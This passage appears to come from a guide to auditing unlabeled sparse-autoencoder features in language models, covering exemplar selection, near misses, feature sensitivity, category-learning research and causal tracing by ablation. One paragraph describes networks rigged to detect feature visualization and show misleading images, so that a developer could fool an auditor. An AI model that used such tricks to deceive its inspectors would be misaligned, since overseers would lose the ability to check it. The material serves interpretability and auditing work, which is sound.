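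Shortening a text can also remove what made the feature fire. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut examples down to the firing token and ten tokens on either side, then ran them through the model again. In dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, 51 percent of latents fired on fewer than 90 percent of their own shortened examples. In dictionaries of about a million latents, the figure was 79 percent. An auditor should therefore rerun every excerpt before showing it, and lengthen those on which the feature no longer fires.

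Finally, some material has to be set aside for testing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate articles for writing and testing descriptions, with about 500,000 tokens in each group, and sets the quartile boundaries using only the first group. Splitting by article is safer than splitting by passage because two passages from one article may share a name or phrase that reveals the answer. The search for duplicates should cover both groups for the same reason.

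### Near misses and random inputs

Examples that all make a feature fire don't show where its pattern stops, so they can't rule out an interpretation that is far too broad. The same problem affects a common way to check a label, which is to ask people whether it fits the feature's strongest firings. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that this measures only recall, the share of firing inputs that the label covers, so the label "text" would get a perfect score.

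Near misses help show where a feature stops firing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds them by looking for inputs where the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar decoder direction does. This method does not require a label. The auditor can also use passages that, as in the intruder test, contain the same word as the firing examples but do not make the feature fire. A third method is to change a firing example one word at a time until the feature stops firing, and show the last two versions side by side. Each method tests a different boundary, so the auditor should note in the set how each near miss was found.

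Random non-firing inputs are mostly easy to reject, but they are needed because they are so common. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical latent fires in less than 0.01 percent of contexts, or fewer than 100 in a million. If a reader wrongly accepts 1 percent of the rest, that adds up to about 10,000 false alarms, or at least 100 for every real firing. A sample of 50 random inputs could easily miss this problem, because it would contain no false alarms about 60 percent of the time.

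Showing people enough random inputs soon becomes expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the cost with importance sampling, which shows raters the most informative inputs more often and corrects for this when calculating the score. This method estimates how well a description fits all inputs, at about one thirtieth of the cost of uniform sampling. Auditors can choose test inputs the same way, as long as they record in the test set how likely each input was to be selected.

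### Prototypes and criticisms

Random draws within each quartile are fair but may repeat the same common pattern. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) propose deliberately choosing both prototypes, which are typical of the data, and criticisms, which the prototypes represent poorly. They argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough to convey a complex dataset.

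The method needs a function $k(x,y)$ that measures how similar two inputs are. Suppose there are $n$ firing inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $S$ is the group chosen as prototypes. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on the paper, gives the score to maximize as

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term rewards prototypes that resemble many inputs, and the second penalizes prototypes that resemble each other. To find criticisms, the method then calculates

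$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j)$$

for each remaining input. A large positive value means that the data contain many inputs like $x$ but the prototypes do not. The method picks inputs where $w$ is far from zero, with an extra term that favors criticisms unlike one another.

In an invented example, a feature fires on four American court cases, four British court cases and two football fixtures written as "Arsenal v Chelsea". Similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between groups, and the auditor wants two prototypes. A pair with one American and one British case scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, a pair with an American case and a fixture scores 0.1, and a pair of American cases scores −0.2. The method therefore chooses one case from each country. For the fixtures, $w$ is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, and for the court cases it is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the fixtures are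 the criticisms. A reader who saw only the prototypes would conclude that the feature is about court cases. The fixtures suggest that it may be about two opposing sides, or just the letter "v".

Because the method uses the absolute value of $w$, it can also pick inputs that the prototypes overrepresent. An auditor looking for firings that the prototypes underrepresent should keep only the positive values. The choice of similarity function matters even more. If the function groups texts by topic, the method will pick texts on unusual topics, which may not be unusual in the respect that the feature responds to. The selection is therefore worth repeating with a second similarity function, such as one that compares the model's activations at the feature's layer.

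There is little evidence that criticisms help people. Jitkrittum reproduces the results of a pilot study in which four people assigned animal pictures to groups. They were right 87.5 percent of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75 percent with prototypes alone, 55 percent with a random sample of the same size, and 56 percent with 100 pictures per species. They also took longer with criticisms, averaging 1.37 minutes per question compared with 1.04 for prototypes alone. With only four participants and large variation in their scores, the difference between 75 and 87.5 percent could easily be due to chance. A stronger reason to include criticisms is that leaving them out hides cases where the feature is known to fire.

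### Synthetic examples

One can also generate an input that makes a feature fire as strongly as possible, instead of searching a corpus for one. For image models, this usually means starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the activation. The result is called a feature visualization. It can reveal a pattern missing from the corpus, but it may have little to do with how the network treats ordinary images.

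Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that networks can be built to produce misleading visualizations. They gave an image classifier a small added circuit that detects whether the input is a natural image or a visualization in progress. For natural images, a chosen unit still responds to feathers. During visualization, the circuit passes on the signal of a different unit, so the picture shows a donut. They did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A second method, which needs no detector, gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical visualizations without changing its accuracy. In principle, a company could use such methods to hide something from an auditor.

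They also tested an unmodified network. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations matched photographs of their own class only about as well as photographs of unrelated classes did. The match improved only in the last third. The test covered one network and one visualization method, though the method is standard.

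Their third argument is mathematical. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and a perfect visualization gives the inputs where it reaches each extreme. A user who predicts 0.5 for every input is never off by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method using this information can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. For instance, two functions of a number $x$ can both be 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, but differ almost everywhere in between because one rises steeply near 0.01 and the other near 0.99. The result applies equally to a viewer that shows only the strongest natural example. It concerns the worst case, and real units may be easier to predict.

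Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to come up with ideas, not to confirm them, and always combining them with natural examples. They add that natural examples can be manipulated too, which matters if the developer supplies the corpus or the examples. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) stays closer to real data by reconstructing the images that most activate a feature, with the feature amplified and with it suppressed. It tests whether these pairs help a language model predict which of two new images activates the feature more.

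Text poses an additional problem because it consists of separate tokens, while optimization makes small continuous changes. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) synthesizes inputs for BERT's neurons without requiring each one to match an actual token, so the result may not be text anyone could type. Natural text is the safer default for an exemplar set. Any synthetic examples should be marked as synthetic and left out of estimates of how common a pattern is.

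### Feature sensitivity

Synthetic text is more useful as a test, because a feature may fire on every positive example in its set and still fail to fire on similar inputs. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on inputs similar to its examples, and they measure it without writing a description.

For each latent, the researchers collected 15 examples that made it fire, drawn from two million tokens of text. They took the ten strongest and sampled the other five, favoring stronger firings. They gave all 15 to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, with the firing tokens marked, and asked it for new texts that kept what the examples shared and varied in the same ways. They then ran ten new texts through the model under study and counted how many made the latent fire. In early trials, adding an automatically written description to the prompt made the new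 texts less likely to make the latent fire, apparently because some descriptions were too vague.

Most latents fired on most of the new texts, but a good label did not guarantee this. In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, but only between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity.

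A latent might fail to activate on a new text because the text was a poor imitation. To check this, the researchers showed people 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent, mixed with real firing examples and unrelated texts. People rated 79 percent of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83 percent of the real ones. This is good evidence that bad writing was not the main cause of the low scores. However, the check covered only latents with high-scoring labels. For an unlabeled feature, both the language model and the human raters might miss what the examples have in common, so a low score could mean either an unreliable feature or an unrecognized pattern.

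The averages also exclude latents with fewer than 15 examples and those that often failed to fire on shortened text. In about 30 percent of the new texts, at most five tokens came before the key word, and these texts failed to activate the latent somewhat more often. Ten texts are too few to estimate a single feature's sensitivity precisely. A latent with a true sensitivity of 75 percent would fire on all ten about 6 percent of the time. An auditor who cares about one feature can generate a hundred texts and add the ones that don't activate it to the exemplar set as near misses.

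### Inputs outside the sample

Examples chosen this way support claims about how the feature behaves on inputs like those in the corpus, and the number of examples limits the precision of those claims. If a pattern accounts for 5 percent of a feature's firings, a random sample of 25 firings will miss it 28 percent of the time. Searching the corpus more thoroughly helps only if the corpus contains the pattern. A phrase that appears on average once in ten million tokens will be absent from a sample of that size about 37 percent of the time. If the phrase appears only in conversations with the deployed model, a corpus of web pages may never contain it.

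Examples also cannot establish which rule the feature follows on new inputs. The feature that fires on court cases and football fixtures might respond to opposing sides or to the letter "v" between two names, and every example in the set fits both rules. Held-out inputs from the same corpus may fit both as well. The auditor can write inputs that fit only one of the rules, such as "Arsenal against Chelsea" and "Henry V Part One", and see which make the feature fire. That may eliminate one rule, but other rules, including some that nobody has thought of, will still fit all the examples. If the safety claim depends on inputs unlike any in the set, it needs evidence about what causes the feature to fire.

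## What people learn from examples they cannot put into words

A set of examples can replace a label only if people who study it can judge inputs it does not contain. Psychologists have researched this ability for decades, mostly by teaching people to sort unfamiliar objects into two categories. For an unlabeled feature, the categories would be inputs that make it fire and inputs that don't. People can learn categories they have no words for, but they usually learn them more slowly than ones they can name, and they may settle on a different criterion from the one the teacher intended.

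### Rules, prototypes and remembered examples

Psychologists disagree about what a learner keeps from the examples. In rule theories, the learner finds a condition for membership, such as "it has a red part", and checks new objects against it. In prototype theories, the learner forms an idea of the average member and compares new objects with it. In exemplar theories, the learner remembers individual examples and compares new objects with all of them. Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed a strict exemplar theory in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, in which judgments come only from remembered examples.

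People might learn a category by storing the average of its examples or by remembering the examples themselves. These two theories often predict the same answers, but they differ when a category has separate clusters. Suppose objects vary only in length, with category A's examples at 0 and 6 and category B's only example at 3. A's average length is also 3, so someone who stored only averages could not tell the categories apart, while someone who remembered the examples would sort all three correctly. If people learn by remembering examples, an auditor could become good at predicting a feature that mixes two unrelated patterns without noticing that there are two, so accurate predictions are poor evidence that a feature represents a single pattern.

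The exemplar model turns memory for examples into a probability. The similarity between a new object $x$ and a remembered example falls exponentially with the distance $d$ between them, and the chance that a person answers "A" is the total similarity to A's examples divided by the total similarity to all examples:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} e^{-c\,d(x,a)}}{\sum_{a \in A} e^{-c\,d(x,a)} + \sum_{b \in B} e^{-c\,d(x,b)}}$$

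The constant $c$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With $c = 1$, suppose a feature has firing examples at 0 and 1 and a non-firing example at 4, and a reader has to judge an input at 2. The similarity to the firing examples is $e^{-2} + e^{-1} \approx 0.50$, and the similarity to the non-firing example is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, so the reader predicts firing with probability 0.79. Adding a near miss, a non-firing example at 2.5, contributes $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$ to the non-firing side and lowers the probability to 0.40. Adding a non-firing example at 10 instead would leave it at 0.79. If the set included the near miss but also showed the firing example at 1 twice, the probability would be 0.54, so the duplicate would reverse about a third of the drop.

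Because similarity falls exponentially with distance, one close match can count for more than several moderate ones. Two examples at distances 1 and 3 have a total similarity of 0.42, while two at distance 2 have only 0.27, although the average distance is the same. Medin and Schaffer tested this kind of prediction in four experiments, and the results favored their model over one in which each property of an object counts independently.

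Distance in this model depends on what the person pays attention to. If objects vary in several properties, the distance is $d(x,y) = \sum_m w_m|x_m - y_m|$, where $w_m$ is the attention given to property $m$. Nosofsky tested this version with 16 objects in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*. He used people's mistakes in identifying individual objects to work out how far apart the objects seemed to them. Those distances, adjusted for attention, accurately predicted how people sorted the same objects in four tasks.

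How much a reader learns from a near miss depends on how similar it looks to a firing example, and a network may treat inputs that look very different to a reader as similar. Researchers can find near misses by looking for other features with similar directions, but a near miss found this way may be close to a firing example in activation space and still look nothing like it. The reader will then learn little from it about other inputs.

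### Six ways to divide eight objects

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) tested how the structure of a category affects learning. They taught people to sort eight objects into two categories of four. The objects varied in three two-valued properties, such as size, color and shape. There are 70 ways to choose the four members of the first category, but only six types of division if we ignore which particular properties and values are used.

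People found it easiest to divide the objects into two categories by one property, such as black against white. The next easiest division used two properties together, for example with black squares and white triangles in one category and white squares and black triangles in the other. Three other kinds of division were harder. One of them was a majority rule, in which one category contained every object with at least two of the properties small, white and triangular. The hardest was a sixth kind, in which changing any one property moved an object to the other category, so people more or less had to memorize all eight objects. Later experiments found the same order.

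The table shows how well the exemplar model would sort the studied objects in four of these divisions, with $c = 1$ and three units of attention in total. In the middle column, the model spreads its attention equally over all the properties, and in the last column it divides its attention among only the properties that matter.

| Division | Correct, equal attention | Correct, attention only to relevant properties |
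|---|---|---|
| One property | 73% | 95% |
| Two properties together | 61% | 70% |
| Majority of three | 69% | 69% |
| Any change switches category | 55% | 55% |

With equal attention to each property, the model learns the majority rule more easily than the two-property division, whereas people find the two-property division easier. If the model ignores the irrelevant property, the two-property division becomes slightly easier for it too. Another possible explanation for people's success on the two-property division is that they find a rule. *Pigeon category learning*, a 2019 paper that revisits the six tasks with birds, describes people's advantage on this division as the accepted hallmark of rule use. Zettersten and Lupyan (2020) recount in *Finding categories through words* that Shepard and colleagues noticed that the divisions people learned easily were also the ones they could state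 simply, and suggested that people might not be able to form such rules without language.

People find the two-property division easier than the three intermediate ones only when they can consider the properties separately. When they perceive the properties as a whole, as with the brightness and saturation of a color, they find it harder. A reader studying an unlabeled feature may have the same difficulty. If the feature responds to a blend of tone and sentence structure that the reader hears as a single quality, the reader can't ignore the irrelevant part. Pairs of examples that differ only in tone, or only in structure, may help the reader separate the two.

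### Categories that resist a verbal rule

Ashby and colleagues study categories that require people to combine measurements with no common unit. A typical experiment uses patches of stripes that vary in width and angle. On a graph of width against angle, a diagonal line separates category A from category B, so a patch's category depends on both. People can learn to sort these patches over hundreds of trials with feedback, but they struggle to say how they do it, since a rule like "the stripes are wider than they are tilted" makes no sense.

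People can also do fairly well on such a task with the wrong rule. Suppose width and angle vary evenly and independently from 0 to 1, and A contains every patch whose width is greater than its angle. Someone who labels a patch A whenever its width is above 0.5 will be right 75 percent of the time. An auditor who scores 75 percent on a feature and offers a simple explanation could be making the same mistake of ignoring a second measurement. The errors would reveal this, because they would all occur where the second measurement changes the answer suggested by the first.

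In 1998, Ashby and colleagues proposed the COVIS model, in which people have two learning systems. One tests rules that a person can state, and the other slowly learns from feedback which response goes with which kind of object. Some of the evidence comes from experiments, cited by Zettersten and Lupyan, in which a second task that occupied people's verbal abilities disrupted their learning of categories with easily stated rules. Ashby and colleagues also found that people learn diagonal categories better when they answer and get feedback than when they only study examples marked A or B. The training method makes little difference for categories with a simple rule.

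Nosofsky and Johansen argue that the exemplar model can explain such results without a second system, because people using a single memory for examples shift their attention between properties and become more or less sensitive to small differences. Categories with simple rules and diagonal categories also differ in difficulty, so an interruption that affects one more than the other doesn't necessarily mean that people use separate systems. The auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because under either account a person may know how to sort inputs without being able to explain it, and practice with feedback is the safer way to teach such a category.

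### Whether names help

Zettersten and Lupyan tested whether categories are harder to learn when people have no good words for the properties involved. In their first experiment, 50 people sorted circles made of three colored slices, with feedback after each of 24 trials. The color of one slice always indicated the correct category. For half the participants, the colors were easy to name, such as blue and orange. The other half saw colors that people rarely call by the same name. One was a yellowish brown whose most common name in an online survey, "mustard", was used by only 7 percent of the people who named it. Participants with nameable colors averaged 84 percent correct, compared with 68 percent for the others.

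The two deciding colors were also easier to tell apart in the nameable group, so a second experiment used red and brown, which were more similar than the hard-to-name pair. The gap shrank to 83 against 75 percent. Across these two experiments, 18 people still got more than a quarter of their answers wrong in the last eight trials, and 16 of them had the hard-to-name colors. Five more experiments, including some with shapes, gave the same result, with effects between about half and one standard deviation. Zettersten and Lupyan argue that a name makes a hypothesis easier to form, since "it is about redness" is simpler to consider than a long description of a pinkish purple.

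In *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023), the difference was 1.06 standard deviations for 90 adults and 0.57 in the final block for 97 children aged four to six. Children who knew more of the difficult color words did better on the categories that used those colors. That fits the idea that the words help, although children with larger vocabularies may be better at the task for other reasons.

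An auditor can borrow the measure of nameability from these experiments. Ask $N$ readers, separately, what a feature's firing examples have in common. If $n_i$ of them give answer $i$, the score is

$$D = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

which is the chance that two readers picked at random gave the same answer. If six out of ten readers say "refusals" and four say "formal letters", $D$ is 0.47. If the other four each say something different, it falls to 0.33. A low score suggests that readers will need more practice, but a high one doesn't show that the popular answer is correct.

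Giving a whole category a new name can help people learn it. Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007) asked people to learn which of 16 aliens to approach and which to avoid, over nine blocks of 16 trials. After each answer and its feedback, some participants also saw or heard a nonsense name for the type of alien, "leebish" or "grecious". The names added no information, since the feedback had already revealed the category, but people who received them learned faster than both people who received no name and people who instead saw the alien move to where its type lived.

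This result may not be reliable. Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, repeated the second experiment online with 76 adults and found no sign that names sped up learning. People given spoken names were about 9 percentage points more accurate than those given written ones, but the two groups with names together did no better than the two without. The analysis treats each person's nine block scores as coming from different people, which exaggerates the certainty of differences between groups and makes changes in learning speed harder to detect. Kaicher calls the result a partial replication. Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, say their online replication failed to reproduce the key result.

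Naming a category may even make it harder to learn. Colunga cites an experiment in which labels made learning worse when the categories depended on texture, because people are used to names that go with shape. A made-up name for a text feature could likewise lead readers to look for a shared topic, because names for groups of texts usually describe their topic. The evidence that nameable properties help people learn is much stronger than the evidence that naming the category does, so it makes more sense to look for words for parts of the pattern.

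### What chick sexers could not explain

Some experts appear to have learned a category that nobody can describe. Hatcheries need to separate male and female chicks within hours of hatching, and professionals do it by looking at a bump the size of a pinhead for about half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that these experts say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

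Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, found that much of the skill of telling male chicks from females could be described. Biederman had looked at published photographs of the chicks' genital bumps on and off for almost twenty years without seeing the difference. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the important area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bump was rounded in males and pointed or flat in females, and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Professionals had learned by sorting live birds while experts checked their work, and none of those interviewed remembered seeing such a diagram.

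To test the description, the researchers showed 18 photographs to people with no experience of chick sexing. Some then spent about a minute reading a page that explained where to look and which shapes to look for, and their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 percent. Sixteen others took the test twice without instructions, and their accuracy went from 59 to 54 percent. The assignment was not random, because the two groups came from different universities, but that would be hard-pressed to explain a gap this large.

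Five professional chick sexers averaged only 72 percent on the same photographs. The photographs overrepresented rare and difficult types, and professionals working with a live chick can press on the bump and watch it change shape. Weighted by how common each type is, the scores are 84 percent for the professionals and 90 percent for the instructed beginners. Professionals report accuracy above 99 percent on the job. They estimated that they took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95 percent and more than three years to reach their peak, mostly because they had to learn the rare types. A minute of instruction therefore replaced some of the early practice, but nobody tested whether the beginners could sex a live bird.

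Biederman and Shiffrar also compared which photographs the beginners and the professionals found difficult. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 before the beginners were instructed to 0.82 afterward. This is better evidence of a shared criterion than the scores alone, because two people can reach the same score while making different mistakes. It is still not conclusive, because a misleading photograph could fool people who use different criteria. All five professionals, for example, misjudged one female whose bump looked rounded from the camera's angle.

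An auditor could try the same method on an unlabeled feature. Someone who has learned to predict when the feature fires would mark the parts of each example that influenced their prediction, and a second person would look for a simple contrast between the marked parts. The auditor would then test the contrast by teaching it to beginners who have not seen the examples. If a minute of instruction substantially raises their accuracy on held-out inputs, the feature is at least partly describable, and the first labeler missed the description.

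### Arranging the set for a reader

A reader who glances once at a screen of 20 examples has had far less practice than the participants in these experiments. Zettersten and Lupyan's participants completed 24 trials and still averaged only 68 to 75 percent with hard-to-name colors, although a single color was enough to classify each case. Lupyan and colleagues used 144 trials. For a feature with no obvious verbal rule, a hundred or more practice judgments seems a reasonable starting point, with more if accuracy is still rising. This number is a guess based on experiments with colored circles and aliens, and text may require more practice.

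The balance of examples matters as well as the total. In the exemplar model, a reader who has seen ten firing examples and one non-firing example, all equally distant from a new input, will predict firing 91 percent of the time. Showing equal numbers of each avoids this bias during practice but suggests that the feature fires half the time, when most features fire rarely. Readers should know the real rate before they judge ordinary text.

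The order of the examples can help or hinder learning. In a 2008 experiment, Kornell and Bjork taught people the styles of 12 painters from six paintings by each. They showed some painters' work in separate blocks, one painter at a time, and mixed the rest together. People were better at matching new paintings to the painters they had studied in the mixed order, but most believed that the blocks had worked at least as well. Mixing probably helped because it put paintings by different artists next to each other, which made the differences easier to see.

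This suggests alternating inputs that activate the feature with inputs that don't, instead of listing the strongest activations first. Each near miss should appear next to the activating input it most resembles. However, paintings by one artist look fairly similar, while the inputs that activate an unlabeled feature may seem to have nothing in common. Readers might then need to see several activating inputs together before they can start looking for differences. Both orders are worth testing with separate groups, scored by accuracy on held-out inputs, because readers' own sense of which order helped is unreliable.

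Finally, readers should commit to an answer before they see whether the feature fired. Zettersten and Lupyan's participants got immediate feedback and repeated a trial if they were wrong. With a network, the feedback can include how strongly the feature fired, so the reader can see when an input was borderline. Inputs used for feedback no longer count as held-out.

### When readers face new inputs

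Two readers can agree on every practice example and still have learned different things. Suppose all the firing examples are formal refusals and all the non-firing ones are casual acceptances, with equal numbers of each. One reader attends only to formality and the other only to refusal, and the two kinds of text are 2 units apart on each scale. Under the exemplar model with $c = 1$, both readers have an 88 percent chance of classifying any practice example correctly. But the reader who attends to refusal has an 88 percent chance of predicting firing on a casual refusal, while the reader who attends to formality has a 12 percent chance.

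Readers can agree on the practice examples and still differ in this way, so the auditor should include new inputs that separate properties which happened to occur together, and record each reader's answers individually. An average of 50 percent on casual refusals could mean that all the readers are unsure, or that half are confident the feature will fire and half are confident it won't. In the second case, the readers have learned two different concepts from the same examples.

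A reader's confidence that a new input fits a feature is weak evidence that it does. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* argues that total similarity to remembered examples may also explain why an object seems familiar or typical. A new input may therefore feel right just because it resembles many of the examples, even if it lacks whatever the feature responds to.

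The experiments also leave out much of the knowledge that an auditor's readers would use. Wills's *Models of Categorization* reviews models of how adults sort abstract shapes when prior knowledge is unlikely to help much. People reading passages of text already know a lot about topics, genres and motives, and they will often see a familiar pattern before they have seen enough examples to justify it. Because readers share much of that knowledge, they may all make the same mistake, and strong agreement among them would then be misleading.

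A reader who correctly predicts the feature's response to every test input may still be using a different criterion from the network, since several rules can fit the same inputs. For example, a feature that seems to respond to refusals may respond to the apologies that usually accompany them. To find out which criterion the network uses, the auditor has to change the inputs and look inside the network.

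## Tracing what causes the feature and what it changes

An auditor who suspects that a refusal feature really responds to apologies can delete the apology from a text and rerun the model. If the feature still fires on the refusal alone, it doesn't depend on the apology, at least in that text. With tests like this, the auditor can describe a feature by its causal role, meaning what makes it fire and what its firing changes later in the model. The tests don't require a label, so they also work for a feature whose examples seem to have nothing in common.

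### What makes the feature fire

The simplest way to find what makes a feature fire is to delete or replace one word of the text at a time and record how the feature's activation changes. The auditor can also learn some of this from the weights, without running any text. Liu and Deng multiply a feature's encoder direction by each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token before the first layer. Tokens with high products tend to make the feature fire. In Llama 3.1 8B, this often gave a coherent group of tokens for features in the first layers, but almost never after the first third of the model. Features in later layers depend more on what earlier layers have computed, so the auditor has to look for the earlier features that feed into them.

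Suppose a feature has an activation of 3.0 on "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". An earlier apology feature contributes 2.0, a refusal feature contributes 0.6, and activity that no known feature explains contributes the other 0.4. Removing the apology feature should reduce the activation to 1.0, but the auditor should run the model without it to check, because removing one feature can change the others. The result applies only to this sentence, so the auditor needs to repeat the test on many held-out inputs to find out whether apologies usually drive the feature.

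### The direct effect on the output

Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running list of numbers at each token, called the residual stream. At the end, the model uses the list to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A feature's direct effect is the part of its contribution that reaches these logits without passing through any later layer. For a token $t$, it is

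$$\Delta \ell_t = z\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{u}_t)$$

where $z$ is the feature's activation, $\mathbf{d}$ is its decoder direction, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the direction that the model uses to score the token.

If the activation is 3 and the product $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{u}_t$ for the token "instead" is 0.4, the feature adds 1.2 to that token's logit. Probabilities depend on the exponentials of the logits, so this multiplies the odds of "instead" by $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ if the other logits stay the same. A probability of 1 percent would rise to 3.2 percent, one of 50 percent to 77 percent, and one of 99 percent only to 99.7 percent. The same direct effect can therefore change the probability a lot or very little, depending on what the other features have contributed.

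This calculation leaves out three things. The feature also changes other tokens' logits. If its product with "but" is 0.1, it adds 0.3 to that logit, and the odds of "instead" relative to "but" rise by a factor of only $e^{0.9} \approx 2.5$. The model also normalizes the residual stream before computing the logits, dividing it by a measure of its size. If that measure is 2, the contribution of 1.2 becomes 0.6, and the odds rise by a factor of 1.8. Later layers may also respond to the feature, adding effects that can be larger than the direct one.

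Liu and Deng computed these products for every token and checked whether each feature's top ten tokens formed a coherent group. A feature passed if the tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About 24 percent of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B, averaged across layers. These shares depend heavily on the thresholds, which the researchers set at the median of one layer about two thirds of the way through each model. Moving the thresholds from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduced the share in the larger model from 50 to 10 percent. The spelling rule also makes it harder for features that promote synonyms with different spellings to pass.

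They then tested whether the top token predicted what a feature does when the model runs. In 16 layers across Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took up to 100 passing features per layer and ablated each one where it fired most strongly. For comparison, they also ablated a feature that had failed all three criteria, fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. Ablating the passing feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while ablating the comparison feature changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.13. Part of the gap may arise because the passing feature was at its peak and the comparison feature may have been firing weakly. The gap is still large enough for the top tokens to be useful in predicting what a feature changes when it fires strongly.

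### Effects on attention

Most features failed the token test but may still do something specific. In attention, the model compares the current token's query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens, and draws most information from the tokens whose keys match best. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the matrices that produce these vectors in the next layer, then looked for features whose queries concentrate on a few keys and features whose keys attract a lot of attention.

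Ablating the identified features changed the relevant attention far more than ablating comparison features did. The median ratio of the two effects was between 43 and 2,161 for query features and between 9 and 37 for key features, depending on the model, layer and attention head. An auditor could therefore describe an unlabeled feature as one that makes later tokens draw more information from the positions where it fires. This method covers only the next layer, so it would miss a feature that affects attention in a later one.

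### Descriptions based on outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used features' effects to write natural-language labels for them in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One of their methods takes the 50 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most, and asks a language model what they have in common. Another sets the feature to a high activation on 32 short random texts and uses the tokens whose logits change most on average. They compared these methods with the usual one, which describes the inputs that make the feature fire.

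The researchers tested the labels on about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers steered the feature and two random ones while the model containing them continued short openings such as "I think". A language model then picked which of the three sets of continuations matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

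Labels based on inputs did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining both kinds of evidence usually worked best on both tests. However, a label can pass the input test by raising the average activation only slightly, and the researchers describe the output test as fairly noisy.

A feature's input and output labels can describe different parts of what it does. One feature fired mainly on text about business competition and promoted words about war. The two labels suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" only when read together. The researchers compared both labels for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For 23, the two labels combined into a fuller description, and for another 23, the output label was a more general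 version of the input label.

Output tokens can also help find inputs for features that never seem to fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 such features in Gemma 2 2B, using texts built from the features' output tokens and labels. They activated 62 percent of the features from the residual stream, but only 9 percent of those from another part of the layers. Most successes came from a text containing only a start marker and a single token. The activated features may still not fire in ordinary use.

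All these labels must be in words, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work poorly for features such as a token's position in a text. If the output tokens form no pattern, the auditor can still report the logit changes themselves.

### Ablation and compensation

When ablating a feature, the auditor should subtract only that feature's contribution from the model's activations. Running the model on the autoencoder's reconstruction without the feature would also remove everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The auditor should ablate the feature at every position where it fires, since it may affect the answer through an earlier token. For a feature that is active on most tokens, its average activation is usually a fairer replacement value than zero.

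Results for individual inputs matter as well as averages. If ablation raises a logit by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is zero, even though the feature affects the logit on every input. The auditor should also measure the change in the whole next-token distribution, in case the feature mainly affects a token nobody thought to check.

Later layers can hide a feature's effect by compensating for its removal. Suppose the feature that adds 1.2 to the logit of "instead" also suppresses a backup feature, whose activation is $\max(0, 2 - z)$, where $z$ is the first feature's activation. When $z = 3$, the backup is inactive. Ablating the first feature sets $z$ to 0 and raises the backup's activation to 2. If the backup's product with "instead" is 0.5, it adds 1.0 to the logit, so the ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2.

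| Run | Original feature | Backup feature | Combined contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Ablation, later features frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation, later features free to respond | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |

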